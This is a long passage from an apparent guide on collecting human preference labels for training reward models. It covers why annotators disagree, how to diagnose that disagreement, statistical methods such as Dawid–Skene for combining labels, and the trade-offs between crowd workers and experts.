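Suppose p₀, the share without strain, is 50%. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance by 15 percentage points, the share becomes 53%. More labels collected under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of that 53%, so changes in one person's judgement don't always average out, even though many of them look like momentary slips.

So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on raters' states, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing model answers. Their most direct prediction is that the preference for comforting answers grows as annotators see more distressing material, and testing it requires access to annotators' work histories. A team that runs its own annotation could record the time of each label and check whether people answer repeated items differently early and late in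 a shift.

### The effect of the question and the answer format

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much the task format matters. They took 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and assigned two of 33 graduate students to each pair. The students scored each answer individually from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two in each pair.

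Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. Individual students' choices matched those implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as compatible with either answer. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends more on the task's design than on the items.

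That conclusion may be too strong. Nobody did the task twice in the same format, so some apparent effects of format may be ordinary inconsistency. With only two annotators per item, one mistake is enough to make an item look contested. The study also doesn't show how much disagreement comes from differences between people. When Dsouza and Kovatchev write that the choice of annotators matters, they are comparing humans with language models.

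The team could still reduce avoidable disagreement by letting annotators declare a tie. In the comparison format, students had no preference in 20% of cases, and without a tie option they would have had to guess. Suppose Ana and Ben have no preference on 20% of pairs and agree on all the others. If they have to guess on those pairs, they will agree on 90% of all pairs, and the formula for converting agreement into accuracy will give each of them a 5% error rate, although neither has made a mistake.

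A "don't know" button lets annotators report that they can't judge the answers, which is different from calling them equally good with a tie. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding such an option to opinion surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers. Some annotators will use the button to avoid difficult items, so the team should track how often each person uses it.

Comparisons may also favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) cite evidence of this tendency in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* and recommend collecting several types of feedback, including ratings and written evaluations. For broad criteria, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking separate questions, such as whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written, instead of asking which answer is "better".

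### Letting annotators review each other's reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four people labelled 500 ChaosNLI items, with more than one label allowed per item, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

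In one item, the premise was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. Four annotators had to decide whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One said yes but later rejected their own reason for that answer, as did the other three. Two chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and all four accepted this reason. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this reason, but two of the others accepted it.

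The share of disagreement that counts as error depends heavily on who judges it. Annotators later rejected 221 (11%) of the 1,933 reasons they had written, while a majority of the other annotators rejected 17%. The annotators had given the 500 items 878 distinct labels, 378 more than one per item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it to an item rejected their own reasons for it. By this definition, 129 labels were errors, equal to about a third of the surplus. If the other annotators' judgements decide instead, 236 labels count as errors, equal to nearly two thirds of the surplus.

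Both figures come from items that annotators had already disagreed on, and NLI differs from comparing chatbot answers. The annotators also saw everyone's reasons when they reviewed their own, so some may have given in to the majority without having made a mistake. Even so, their reviews are better evidence than a researcher's guess about why two people disagreed.

Chew and colleagues analysed the same data using two definitions of a mistake. The first counted labels that departed from the consensus, and the odds of a mistake were nine times higher on ambiguous items. The second counted labels that the annotator later rejected. By that definition, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items, and almost all the structured variation was between annotators. Annotators tended to stand by their readings of ambiguous items even when others disagreed.

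Their analysis, which modelled who accepted whose reasons, can also help a team decide whether a task has one shared truth. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, some items are probably just hard, and the team should clarify them or improve the instructions. If it depends on who is judging, or on particular pairs of people, annotators may have different but stable readings, and the team should preserve each person's labels. Chew and colleagues think VariErr is closer to the second case, but with only four annotators the evidence is weak. Acceptance also depended almost as much on the item as on the judge, and the differences between judges could just mean that some were stricter.

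### A procedure for diagnosing disagreement

A team can combine these tests in its pilot, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item after a gap | The annotator changes their answer | A slip or no real preference | Drop the label if one answer is clearly better, otherwise allow ties or "don't know" |
| Swap the order of the answers | The annotator clicks on the same side again | Habit or inattention | Drop the label and check the annotator's other work |
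| Reword the question | The annotator changes their answer | The wording influences the choice | Fix the instructions |
| Ask for reasons | Annotators apply different criteria | They understand "better" differently | Define it, or ask about each criterion separately |
| Have annotators review the reasons | The author rejects their own reason | A mistake | Drop the label |
| Have annotators review the reasons | Everyone accepts reasons for both answers | Ambiguity or taste | Keep the spread of labels |

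Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For the programming team's 10,000 pairs, repeating 5% would add 500 labels, which would take about 83 hours and cost between $2,500 and $9,200. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who clicks at random but not to rank careful annotators. If Ana gives the same answer on 18 of 20 repeats, her true consistency rate could plausibly be between 70% and 97%.

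Rewording a question takes more care, because a small change can alter its meaning. An annotator could consistently answer yes to "Is this response accurate?" and no to "Is this response accurate and complete?" The team should also check whether the average changes, as it did for the reactor requests.

Annotators should write their reasons when they choose a label, because an explanation requested weeks later may not be the real one. In VariErr, each annotator took about three minutes to label an item and explain the label, and nearly two more to review the reasons. That is practical for a 200-pair pilot but slow for 10,000 pairs. Reasons can be useful even when labels don't change. Riedler and colleagues examined 850 cases in which one person had judged both a caption and its photo, and in 157 of them the person gave the same label for a different reason.

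Suppose Ana prefers the shorter of two functions, and Ben prefers the longer one because it handles an empty list. If Ana reads Ben's reason and realises that the short function crashes on an empty list, she made a mistake. If she replies that the user had ruled out empty lists, she and Ben have read the request differently, and the team should check which reading the prompt supports. If instead both functions handle empty lists and Ana just finds the short one easier to read, the disagreement is a difference of opinion, and the team should keep both labels.

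None of these tests detects a false belief that the annotators share. If Ana and Ben both think that converting a list to a set preserves its order, they will approve each other's explanations, and only outside evidence, such as running the code, will reveal the error.

### Mistaking noise for opinion, and opinion for noise

Xu and colleagues make the strongest case for preserving disagreement, arguing that variation in labels reflects the diversity of human values and that researchers should preserve it for its own sake, even when it doesn't improve a model's performance. They acknowledge that telling this variation apart from error is still a practical problem.

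Labeling errors are a serious problem if a team treats every label as a point of view. Suppose five annotators judge whether code works, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. At least one will dissent on 67% of the items, so most of the dataset will look contested even though every item has a right answer. A model trained to reproduce the spread of labels would learn that a fifth of people accept broken code. For the reactor requests, the annotator who rated one request 0 would appear to have permissive views on nuclear sabotage, even though the same person rated an equivalent request 100.

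Treating differences of opinion as noise can be just as misleading, and the usual quality checks may hide the damage. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones. Two randomly chosen annotators will agree 58% of the time. If the team removes everyone who usually disagrees with the majority, agreement rises to 100%, even though the team has corrected no mistakes. The model will then learn nothing about a preference that 30% of its users may share.

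Removing contested items instead of people has a similar effect. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that dropping the 10 to 13% of items with the largest disagreements raised agreement from moderate to high. The contested items were mostly different for scores and for comparisons, so the data a team discarded would depend on which format it used, a choice that has little to do with the quality of the answers.

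Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one answer about as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree. They also found that benchmarks with AI judges can penalise a model for asking what an unclear request means, because the judge picks a winner even where people disagree.

Many uses of labels require a single answer. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote but publishes the dissenting opinions. A team can likewise train on the majority label where it has to but store each annotator's choice and reason, so it can revisit the decision if it later finds it mistook a difference of opinion for an error.

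## Combining several people's labels into one answer

When a question has a right answer, such as whether a Python function runs, the programming team usually wants one answer per item, even if its annotators disagree. Aggregation methods produce that answer or a probability for each possible answer. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each annotator.

### Majority vote and weighted votes

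*SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013) describes majority vote as the most common method in practice. Majority vote gives everyone's label the same weight, which only makes sense if the annotators are about equally accurate.

Suppose one answer in every pair works and the other fails. Carla picks the right one 90% of the time, Dan and Eve each do so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

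0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 79.2%

Carla alone would have been right 90% of the time, so adding Dan and Eve made the answers worse.

If the team knew these accuracies, it could do better by weighting the votes. Assume that answers A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. An annotator with accuracy p votes for B with probability p if B is right and 1 − p if A is right. A vote for B therefore multiplies the odds in B's favour by p/(1 − p), and a vote for A divides them by the same amount. Because the errors are independent, the team can multiply these factors together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

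log(P(B is right) / P(A is right)) = Σ_a v_a × log(p_a / (1 − p_a))

Here v_a is +1 if annotator a voted for B and −1 if they voted for A. Each person's vote has weight log(p/(1 − p)), and the side with the larger total wins. If the accuracies are known and the errors are independent, no other rule gets more answers right on average.

Carla's weight is log 9 = 2.20, while Dan and Eve have log 1.5 = 0.41 each. Even together they can't outvote her, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. When Dan and Eve both disagree with Carla, the odds are 9 to 2.25 in her favour, so her answer is 80% likely to be right. This rises to 90% if one of them agrees with her and 95% if both do.

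Weighting the votes often doesn't change the answer. If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the two weaker ones have a combined weight of 2.23 against 2.20 for the best one, so the weighted vote always picks the same answer as the majority. An annotator who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is right only 30% of the time has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

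The weights are also sensitive to errors in estimated accuracy when the estimate is close to 100%. An annotator who got all of their first five items right would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. The team would have to pull such estimates towards the average until it had more labels from that person.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The team doesn't know how accurate its annotators are, and measuring their accuracy seems to require the answers it is trying to find. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the same problem in patients' records, where the true response was unavailable, by estimating the true answers and the annotators' error rates together.

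Their model has two kinds of unknowns. The first is how common each true answer is, written p_c for answer c. The second is a confusion matrix for each annotator, which gives the probability π^(a)_cl that annotator a chooses label l when the true answer is c. For a lenient annotator who checks whether code runs, it might look like this:

| | Says it runs | Says it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 95% | 5% |
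| Code fails | 60% | 40% |

When this annotator says that code runs, the odds that it does rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.60 ≈ 1.6, while their saying it fails raises the odds of failure by a factor of 0.40/0.05 = 8. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

If l_ia is the label annotator a gave to item i, the probability of all the labels the team has collected is

L = Π_i Σ_c p_c × Π_a π^(a)_(c, l_ia)

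For each item, the formula multiplies the frequency of each possible true answer by the probability of the labels people gave if that answer were true, and adds up the results. It then multiplies these sums across all items. The aim is to find the frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize L.

No simple formula gives the solution, but an algorithm called expectation maximisation (EM) can search for it. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, start it from the majority vote and then alternate between two steps:

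1. Treat the current answers as correct. Estimate p_c as the share of items with answer c, and π^(a)_cl as the share of those items to which annotator a gave label l.
2. Treat these estimates as correct. For each item, calculate p_c × Π_a π^(a)_(c, l_ia) for every possible answer, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

After the first round, the answers are probabilities, so an item that is 70% likely to be A counts as 0.7 of an item in the calculations for A and 0.3 in those for B. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing much.

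Suppose Carla, Dan and Eve label 1,000 pairs, and nobody knows their accuracies. The table shows how their votes would split on average. A and B are the correct answer equally often, and no annotator favours either one, so each annotator's confusion matrix reduces to a single accuracy.

| Votes | Pairs | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
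| All three agree | 340 | 98% | 95% |
| Eve disagrees with the others | 240 | 82% | 90% |
| Dan disagrees with the others | 240 | 82% | 90% |
| Carla disagrees with the others | 180 | 69% | 20% |

Carla is in the majority on 820 pairs, and Dan and Eve on 760 each, so the first step estimates their accuracies at 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. In the second step, the odds that Carla is right when she disagrees with both Dan and Eve are (0.82/0.18) ÷ (0.76/0.24)² = 0.45, or a probability of 31%. The majority's label is still chosen, but Carla's label gets a higher probability than it would under a simple majority vote.

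In the next round, Carla's accuracy is (340 × 0.979 + 480 × 0.82 + 180 × 0.312)/1,000 = 0.78, and Dan's and Eve's are 0.70. All three fall because each person's own vote had helped to decide the majority. Dan's and Eve's fall more than Carla's, so her chance of being right when both others disagree with her rises to 41%. It passes 50% in the sixth round and eventually reaches 80%.

Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and it is very slow here. Zheng, Li and colleagues, in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017), give 0.001 as an example of a stopping threshold. A program that stopped once the estimated accuracies changed by less than that per round would run for roughly 40 rounds. It would then put Carla's accuracy at 0.83 and her chance of being right when alone at 65%. It would take hundreds more rounds for that chance to get close to 80%.

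### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

It may seem surprising that the algorithm can single out Carla at all. The information comes from how often each pair of annotators agrees. For two people with accuracies p and q and independent errors,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Carla agrees with Dan on 58% of pairs and with Eve on 58%, but Dan and Eve agree on only 52%. The left side of the equation is therefore 0.16 for Carla and Dan, 0.16 for Carla and Eve, and 0.04 for Dan and Eve. Multiplying Carla's two values and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64 for her, so her accuracy is 90%. Ana and Ben's pilot could not have shown who was better, because two annotators have only one agreement rate, which is not enough to work out two unknown accuracies.

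The estimate is sensitive to small changes in agreement when some annotators are close to guessing. If Dan and Eve had agreed on 513 pairs instead of 520, a difference well within the range of chance, the same calculation would put Carla's accuracy above 99%. More annotators, or some items with known answers, would make the estimate more reliable.

The equation works equally well if Carla is right 10% of the time and Dan and Eve 40%, with every true answer reversed. We can't tell which solution is correct from the labels alone, so we have to assume that annotators are better than chance on the whole. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, build this assumption into their model by excluding annotators who do worse than chance. Starting from the majority vote usually has a similar effect, and still allows for a few people whose labels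 are mostly backwards, perhaps because they mixed up the buttons.

Annotators' errors must also be independent given the true answer. Two good annotators can often agree without violating this assumption, because they are both right. But if they agree because they share mistakes, the model treats that agreement as evidence of accuracy and may give the most weight to the wrong people.

Finally, each item must have one true answer. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones. With enough labels, the model would estimate the first group's accuracy at 100% and the second group's at 0%. It would then count every vote for a detailed answer as evidence for the short one, which is worse than ignoring the minority. In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) advise against aggregating labels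 when a task is subjective, when its instructions are ambiguous or when annotators share a bias.

### Extensions of the model

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true answer as equally hard. GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each item its own difficulty:

P(annotator a is right on item i) = σ(α_a × β_i)

Here σ is the logistic function also used in reward models, α_a is the annotator's ability, and β_i is positive and larger for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. Mistakes on hard items therefore lower an annotator's estimated ability only slightly.

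Han and colleagues fitted several models to five dentists' judgements of tooth decay in about 4,000 X-rays. Dawid and Skene's model predicted more evenly split votes than there were, while models that included the difficulty of each X-ray came much closer. This tested how well the models predicted the dentists' judgements, so it doesn't show that including difficulty gave better diagnoses.

GLAD also cannot represent an item that most competent people get wrong, because it gives any annotator with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right, however hard the item is. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) studies older models from educational testing, in which the chance of being right is σ(ability − difficulty). An annotator with an ability of 1 then has a 12% chance of being right on an item with a difficulty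 of 3. Such a model can represent an item that fools most people, but the labels may not be enough to identify it. If 88% of annotators choose the wrong answer, the item looks much like an easy one that the other 12% got wrong by mistake.

MACE, from 2013, is designed to detect careless annotators. It assumes that each annotator either gives the true answer or, with some probability, ignores the item and answers out of habit. Someone who clicks on the left of two answers without reading in 30% of cases would be correct every time the true answer is on the left and 70% of the time when it is on the right. For a question with five possible labels, MACE estimates five numbers per annotator, compared with 20 for the full confusion matrix in Dawid and Skene's model. But it cannot describe an attentive annotator who regularly confuses two particular labels.

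Other methods use the content of the items as well as the labels. Wullschleger and colleagues trace this approach to a 2010 paper by Vikas Raykar and others, who trained a classifier while estimating the annotators' accuracies. The classifier's prediction for an item replaces the general frequency p_c. For example, if a function contains an obvious syntax error, the classifier can give it a low probability of running before any annotator has looked at it.

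Using a classifier to help combine people's labels can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) sorted about 126,000 images into 100 categories with 80% accuracy, using 0.35 labels per image. Without a classifier, they needed 6.7 times as many labels. They simulated the annotators, basing the error patterns on 2,680 labels from 67 people. They found that simulations with evenly spread errors made the task look easier than it is, because people tend to confuse particular categories. They also had to prevent the classifier from reinforcing its own mistakes. In Wullschleger and colleagues' tests, some methods that learn from individual labels produced better classifiers than training on the majority vote, but none significantly improved both the classifications and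 how well the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy.

Free text and rankings need a different approach, since two annotators will rarely write the same explanation or put ten answers in the same order. Braylan and colleagues model the distances between labels instead of counting exact matches. Suppose three annotators rank four answers as ABCD, ABDC and DCBA. If the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of answers they order differently, the first two are 1 apart, the first and third are 6 apart, and the second and third are 5 apart. A simple rule would choose ABDC because it has the smallest average distance to the others. More elaborate versions give more weight to annotators whose labels are usually close to everyone else's. For text, the result depends on how distance is measured. A measure that counts shared words could place "the function handles empty lists" very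 close to "the function never handles empty lists", even though they have opposite meanings.

### How much these methods gain over majority vote

Three benchmarks have compared aggregation methods on real labels that had an answer key. Sheshadri and Lease used ten datasets, seven of them with two possible answers. Zheng and colleagues tested 17 methods on five datasets. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) used 19 datasets, several of which also appear in the earlier benchmarks. The table shows the share of items each method got right.

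| Benchmark | Data | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and Lease | Average of seven two-way datasets | 79.2% | 82.2% | 78.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether two product listings match | 89.7% | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether a tweet is positive about a company | 93.3% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Relevance of documents | 54.2% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
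| Zheng and colleagues | Age ratings of websites | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Average of 19 datasets | 82.0% | 83.1% | 83.1% |

Dawid and Skene's model usually gains a few percentage points over majority vote. This can be worthwhile, since on the product listings the model removed nearly two fifths of majority vote's errors. But its average gain in the largest benchmark is only 1.1 points, and Li and colleagues could not rule out chance. GLAD had almost the same average gain, and its advantage was more consistent across datasets, but it took over three hours on the largest dataset, compared with 3.5 seconds for majority vote.

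A confusion matrix helps in cases like the product listings, where annotators often missed matches but rarely declared a false one. They could tell that two products were different as soon as they spotted one difference, but to confirm a match they had to check every detail. A "yes" was therefore stronger evidence than a "no", which a single accuracy per annotator can't capture. The team's question about whether code runs may have a similar asymmetry, because one visible bug is enough to show that a function fails. Its comparisons of two answers probably don't, as long as the answers appear on the left and right at random, so a confusion matrix for those would mostly measure whether someone prefers clicking on one side.

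Every method scored around 36% on the website ratings, which is odd because the average annotator matched the answer key 65% of the time. Majority vote also scored 88% on a similar website-rating task in Sheshadri and Lease's benchmark. The low scores may therefore be due more to the data than to the methods. A few prolific but inaccurate annotators could explain them, and so could errors in the answer key.

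Weighting can also make the combined labels worse. On the document-relevance data, ZenCrowd, which estimates a single accuracy for each annotator, scored 48.2%, six points below majority vote. More recently, Wullschleger and colleagues compared methods on six datasets and again found that none was best on all of them.

Sheshadri and Lease also replaced the real labels with simulated ones, in which annotators made independent errors. When the annotators were right 75% of the time on average, majority vote found 82.4% of the true answers and Dawid and Skene's model found 91.2%. At an average accuracy of 65%, the gap grew to 18 points (67.2% and 85.3%). These gains are several times larger than the three points on the real labels. Sheshadri and Lease warn that the simulation may exaggerate the differences between methods. One likely reason is that real annotators share some of their mistakes,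 and weighting that assumes independent errors cannot correct these.

Weighting annotators helps little when they are similarly accurate or nearly always right. In Sheshadri and Lease's data on the order of events, majority vote was right 93.9% of the time, and none of the more complex methods did better. Collecting many labels per item also leaves less room for improvement. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right on 94% of items. Li and colleagues argue that most real datasets have at least five labels per item from mostly good annotators, which would explain why majority vote is so hard to beat.

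The gains also disappear when each person has labelled only a few items. Suppose the team collects three labels for each of its 10,000 pairs. If 30 annotators split the work equally, each labels 1,000 pairs. Even with an answer key, the team's estimate of accuracy for an annotator who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If 3,000 people labelled ten pairs each, the standard error would be 13 points, and the weights would be mostly noise. Zheng and colleagues found that crowd work tends to fall between these extremes, with a few people doing a large share of the work and most doing very little. Methods that pull uncertain estimates towards a typical value cope better when people have labelled few items. One of them, a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's model, tied for the highest average in Li and colleagues' benchmark, at 83.5%.

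The same model can combine labels from AI systems. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several language models label the same items and each seems to have its own biases. Their errors must still be independent, which may be harder to achieve with language models trained on similar data.

The three older benchmarks contain no datasets of comparisons between chatbot answers, so the team can't assume that the gains will carry over. It can try both methods with little effort if it has recorded who gave each label. The choice only matters for items on which majority vote and the weighted vote give different answers, such as the 180 pairs on which Carla's label differed from everyone else's. If there are only a few such items, the team can use majority vote. Otherwise, it can run the code for a random sample of them to see which method to use.

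## Choosing annotators and deciding how many labels to buy

Weighting annotators by skill helps the programming team make better use of the labels it already has. Before it buys any labels, the team has to decide who should label its 10,000 pairs and how many labels each pair needs.

### What repeated labels buy

If annotators make independent errors, the gain from a majority vote depends on how accurate they are to begin with.

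| Accuracy of one label | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

When annotators are barely better than guessing, a majority vote of eleven labels is only eight percentage points more accurate than a single label. If most annotators choose the wrong answer, as in the last row, adding labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

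Average accuracy can hide this last case. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on 73% of the pairs but only 40% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the better-looking answer has a subtle bug. Their average accuracy is 80%. A majority vote of three labels per pair raises it to only 82%, and a vote of eleven gives just under 80%, slightly worse than a single label. Extra labels add little on the easy pairs, where one label is usually right, and make the vote less accurate on the hard ones.

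Errors in this example are correlated, because annotators tend to go wrong on the same pairs. If ρ is the correlation between two annotators' errors, the share of correct labels among n annotators varies as much as it would among this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n when errors are independent. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. At ρ = 0.3, three labels are worth 1.9 independent ones and eleven are worth 2.75. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of labels is worth more than 3.3 independent ones. The formula shows roughly how quickly extra labels stop helping, but it doesn't predict the majority's exact accuracy or show that the majority can become less accurate as labels are added.

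Measuring ρ, the correlation between annotators' errors, requires knowing the correct labels for some pairs. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 40 of 200 pairs wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 8 pairs. If they are both wrong on 18, ρ is about 0.3.

### Repeating labels or labelling new pairs

Instead of buying three labels for one pair, the team could buy one label for each of three pairs. Suppose it wants its reward model to learn how often the shorter of two answers is better, and the true figure is 60%. With a noise rate ε of 20%, annotators will pick the shorter answer 0.2 + (1 − 2 × 0.2) × 0.6 = 56% of the time. The noise has shrunk the difference from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε, from ten points to six. Because the number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, each noisy label carries about

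(1 − 2ε)²

as much information as a clean one. At 20% noise that is 0.36, so 10,000 noisy labels are worth 3,600 clean ones. At 40% noise they are worth only 400.

This approximation works for patterns close to 50–50. If the shorter answer were better 90% of the time, a label with 20% noise would be worth only about 0.17 of a clean one. The approximation also assumes that errors are random across pairs and equally likely in either direction. If annotators favour long answers whether or not they are better, labelling new pairs repeats the mistake.

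With a budget of 10,000 labels and new pairs for free, the team can label 10,000 pairs once, which is worth 3,600 clean labels. Or it can label 3,333 pairs three times. The majority vote reduces the noise rate to 10.4%, so each pair is now worth 0.63 of a clean label, but the total is only about 2,100. If making a new pair costs as much as c labels, three labels are the better choice when

0.63 / (c + 3) > 0.36 / (c + 1)

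This is true when c is more than about 1.7. For the programming team, a new pair needs a question from a user and two answers from a model, which usually costs cents, while ten minutes of an annotator's time costs $5 to $18, so single labels are clearly the better choice. They would be the worse choice if a programmer had to spend half an hour writing each question, because c would then be about 3.

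The threshold is 4.1 for annotators who are right 90% of the time and 0.7 for those who are right 60% of the time, so repetition becomes worthwhile at a lower cost per new pair when labels are less accurate. The threshold never falls below 0.6, and it rises sharply when annotators share errors. In the example with easy and hard pairs, three labels raise accuracy by only two points, and a new pair would have to cost as much as about 15 labels before repetition made sense.

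All of this applies to training data. If the team will use a few hundred pairs to score models or test annotators, each pair needs to be right, and it makes sense to spend much more on each one.

### Crowd workers and experts

Paying several non-experts instead of one expert became popular in language research after a 2008 paper by Rion Snow and colleagues. The paper showed that non-experts' combined labels could match expert quality on a range of tasks, as Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Also in 2008, Victor Sheng and colleagues studied when another label for the same item is worth getting.

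Crowd workers are still cheap. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid them $12 an hour, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) paid the equivalent of $15. Expert pay is much higher and varies widely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more, and PYMNTS found $400 offers for attorneys in October 2026. On AITraining.jobs, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance in early December was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Differences between the jobs must explain some of that gap, but a team that assumes price reflects skill could easily overpay.

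AI companies are spending heavily on this work. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That is 70% more than in all of 2025, which puts the 2025 figure at about $360 million. About 91% came from companies that build AI models.

Whether experts are worth their price depends mostly on how much better than chance the crowd is. A label from an expert who is right 95% of the time is worth 0.81 of a clean label, and one from a crowd worker who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.36, so the expert's label is worth 2.25 times as much. At $110 an hour against $12, it costs nine times as much, so the crowd is the better buy. If the crowd is right only 60% of the time, the expert's label is worth 20 times as much, and the expert is the better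 buy. The two break even when the crowd is right about 65% of the time, assuming that new pairs are free and that crowd workers' errors are random.

The advertised price of crowd labels can also understate their real cost. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowd workers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 people, mostly because of inattention, but still had to pay them, which raised the cost per 100 usable examples to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 and were right more often, 80.8% of the time compared with 68.5% for crowd workers who had described themselves as experts in English, although the samples were too small for the difference in accuracy to be statistically significant.

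AI models are now also an alternative to crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from a published political or social research project. They consistently agreed less with the project's human coders than AI models did. The models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. Half the texts were those on which AI models had disagreed most, and labelling only 20 texts gave the workers little chance to learn the coding rules. Training might have improved their results, but it would also have added to the cost.

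### Test questions, qualifications and second opinions

Teams usually screen for bad annotators by mixing in test questions whose answers they already know. Suppose a team gives each annotator 20 test questions and keeps anyone who gets at least 14 right. Someone who guesses between two answers has a 6% chance of passing. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a 91% chance, but someone who is right only 60% of the time still has a 25% chance. If the team instead used four questions and allowed no mistakes, 6% of guessers would still pass, but the team would lose 59% of the annotators who are right 80% of the time.

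Twenty test questions at ten minutes each take an annotator more than three hours. Testing 30 annotators this way adds 600 labels, which is affordable on a job of 10,000. Testing 3,000 annotators adds 60,000, six times as many as the job itself. Test questions therefore suit a small, stable group of annotators much better than a large crowd.

Test questions also tend to be too easy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* took four test questions from items on which people had agreed strongly in an earlier round. Such questions can show whether someone understands the task and is paying attention, but not how well they label items that divide people. And if the earlier annotators had all given the same wrong answer, the test would reject anyone who answered correctly.

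Teams also screen annotators before they start. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* required some college education, English as a first language and approval for at least 95% of past work. An approval rate mainly shows that earlier clients didn't reject the work, and clients rarely reject any. In a study by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, clients on the research platform Prolific approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions. People's own accounts of their skills aren't much more reliable, as the self-described English experts showed.

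After annotators have labeled the items, an adjudicator can recheck those on which they disagree. If two annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of items. An adjudicator who settles all of those correctly raises accuracy to 96%. On the remaining 4%, both annotators made the same mistake, so nobody rechecked those items. If the correlation between the annotators' errors, ρ, is 0.3, that share rises to 8.8%.

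Adjudicated answers also make the annotators look more accurate than they are, because any mistake they share becomes part of the answer key. In the same example, each annotator would appear to be right 84% of the time with independent errors and 89% with correlated ones, although the true figure is 80% in both cases. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) rechecked every disagreement about whether an AI agent's work met a given requirement. Measured against the final labels, hired annotators scored about 95% on both research reports and coding tasks, while internal annotators scored 94% and 86%. These scores average the accuracy on met and unmet requirements. If the rechecking left agreed labels alone, the true scores could be lower for the same reason.

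### Annotators who secretly use language models

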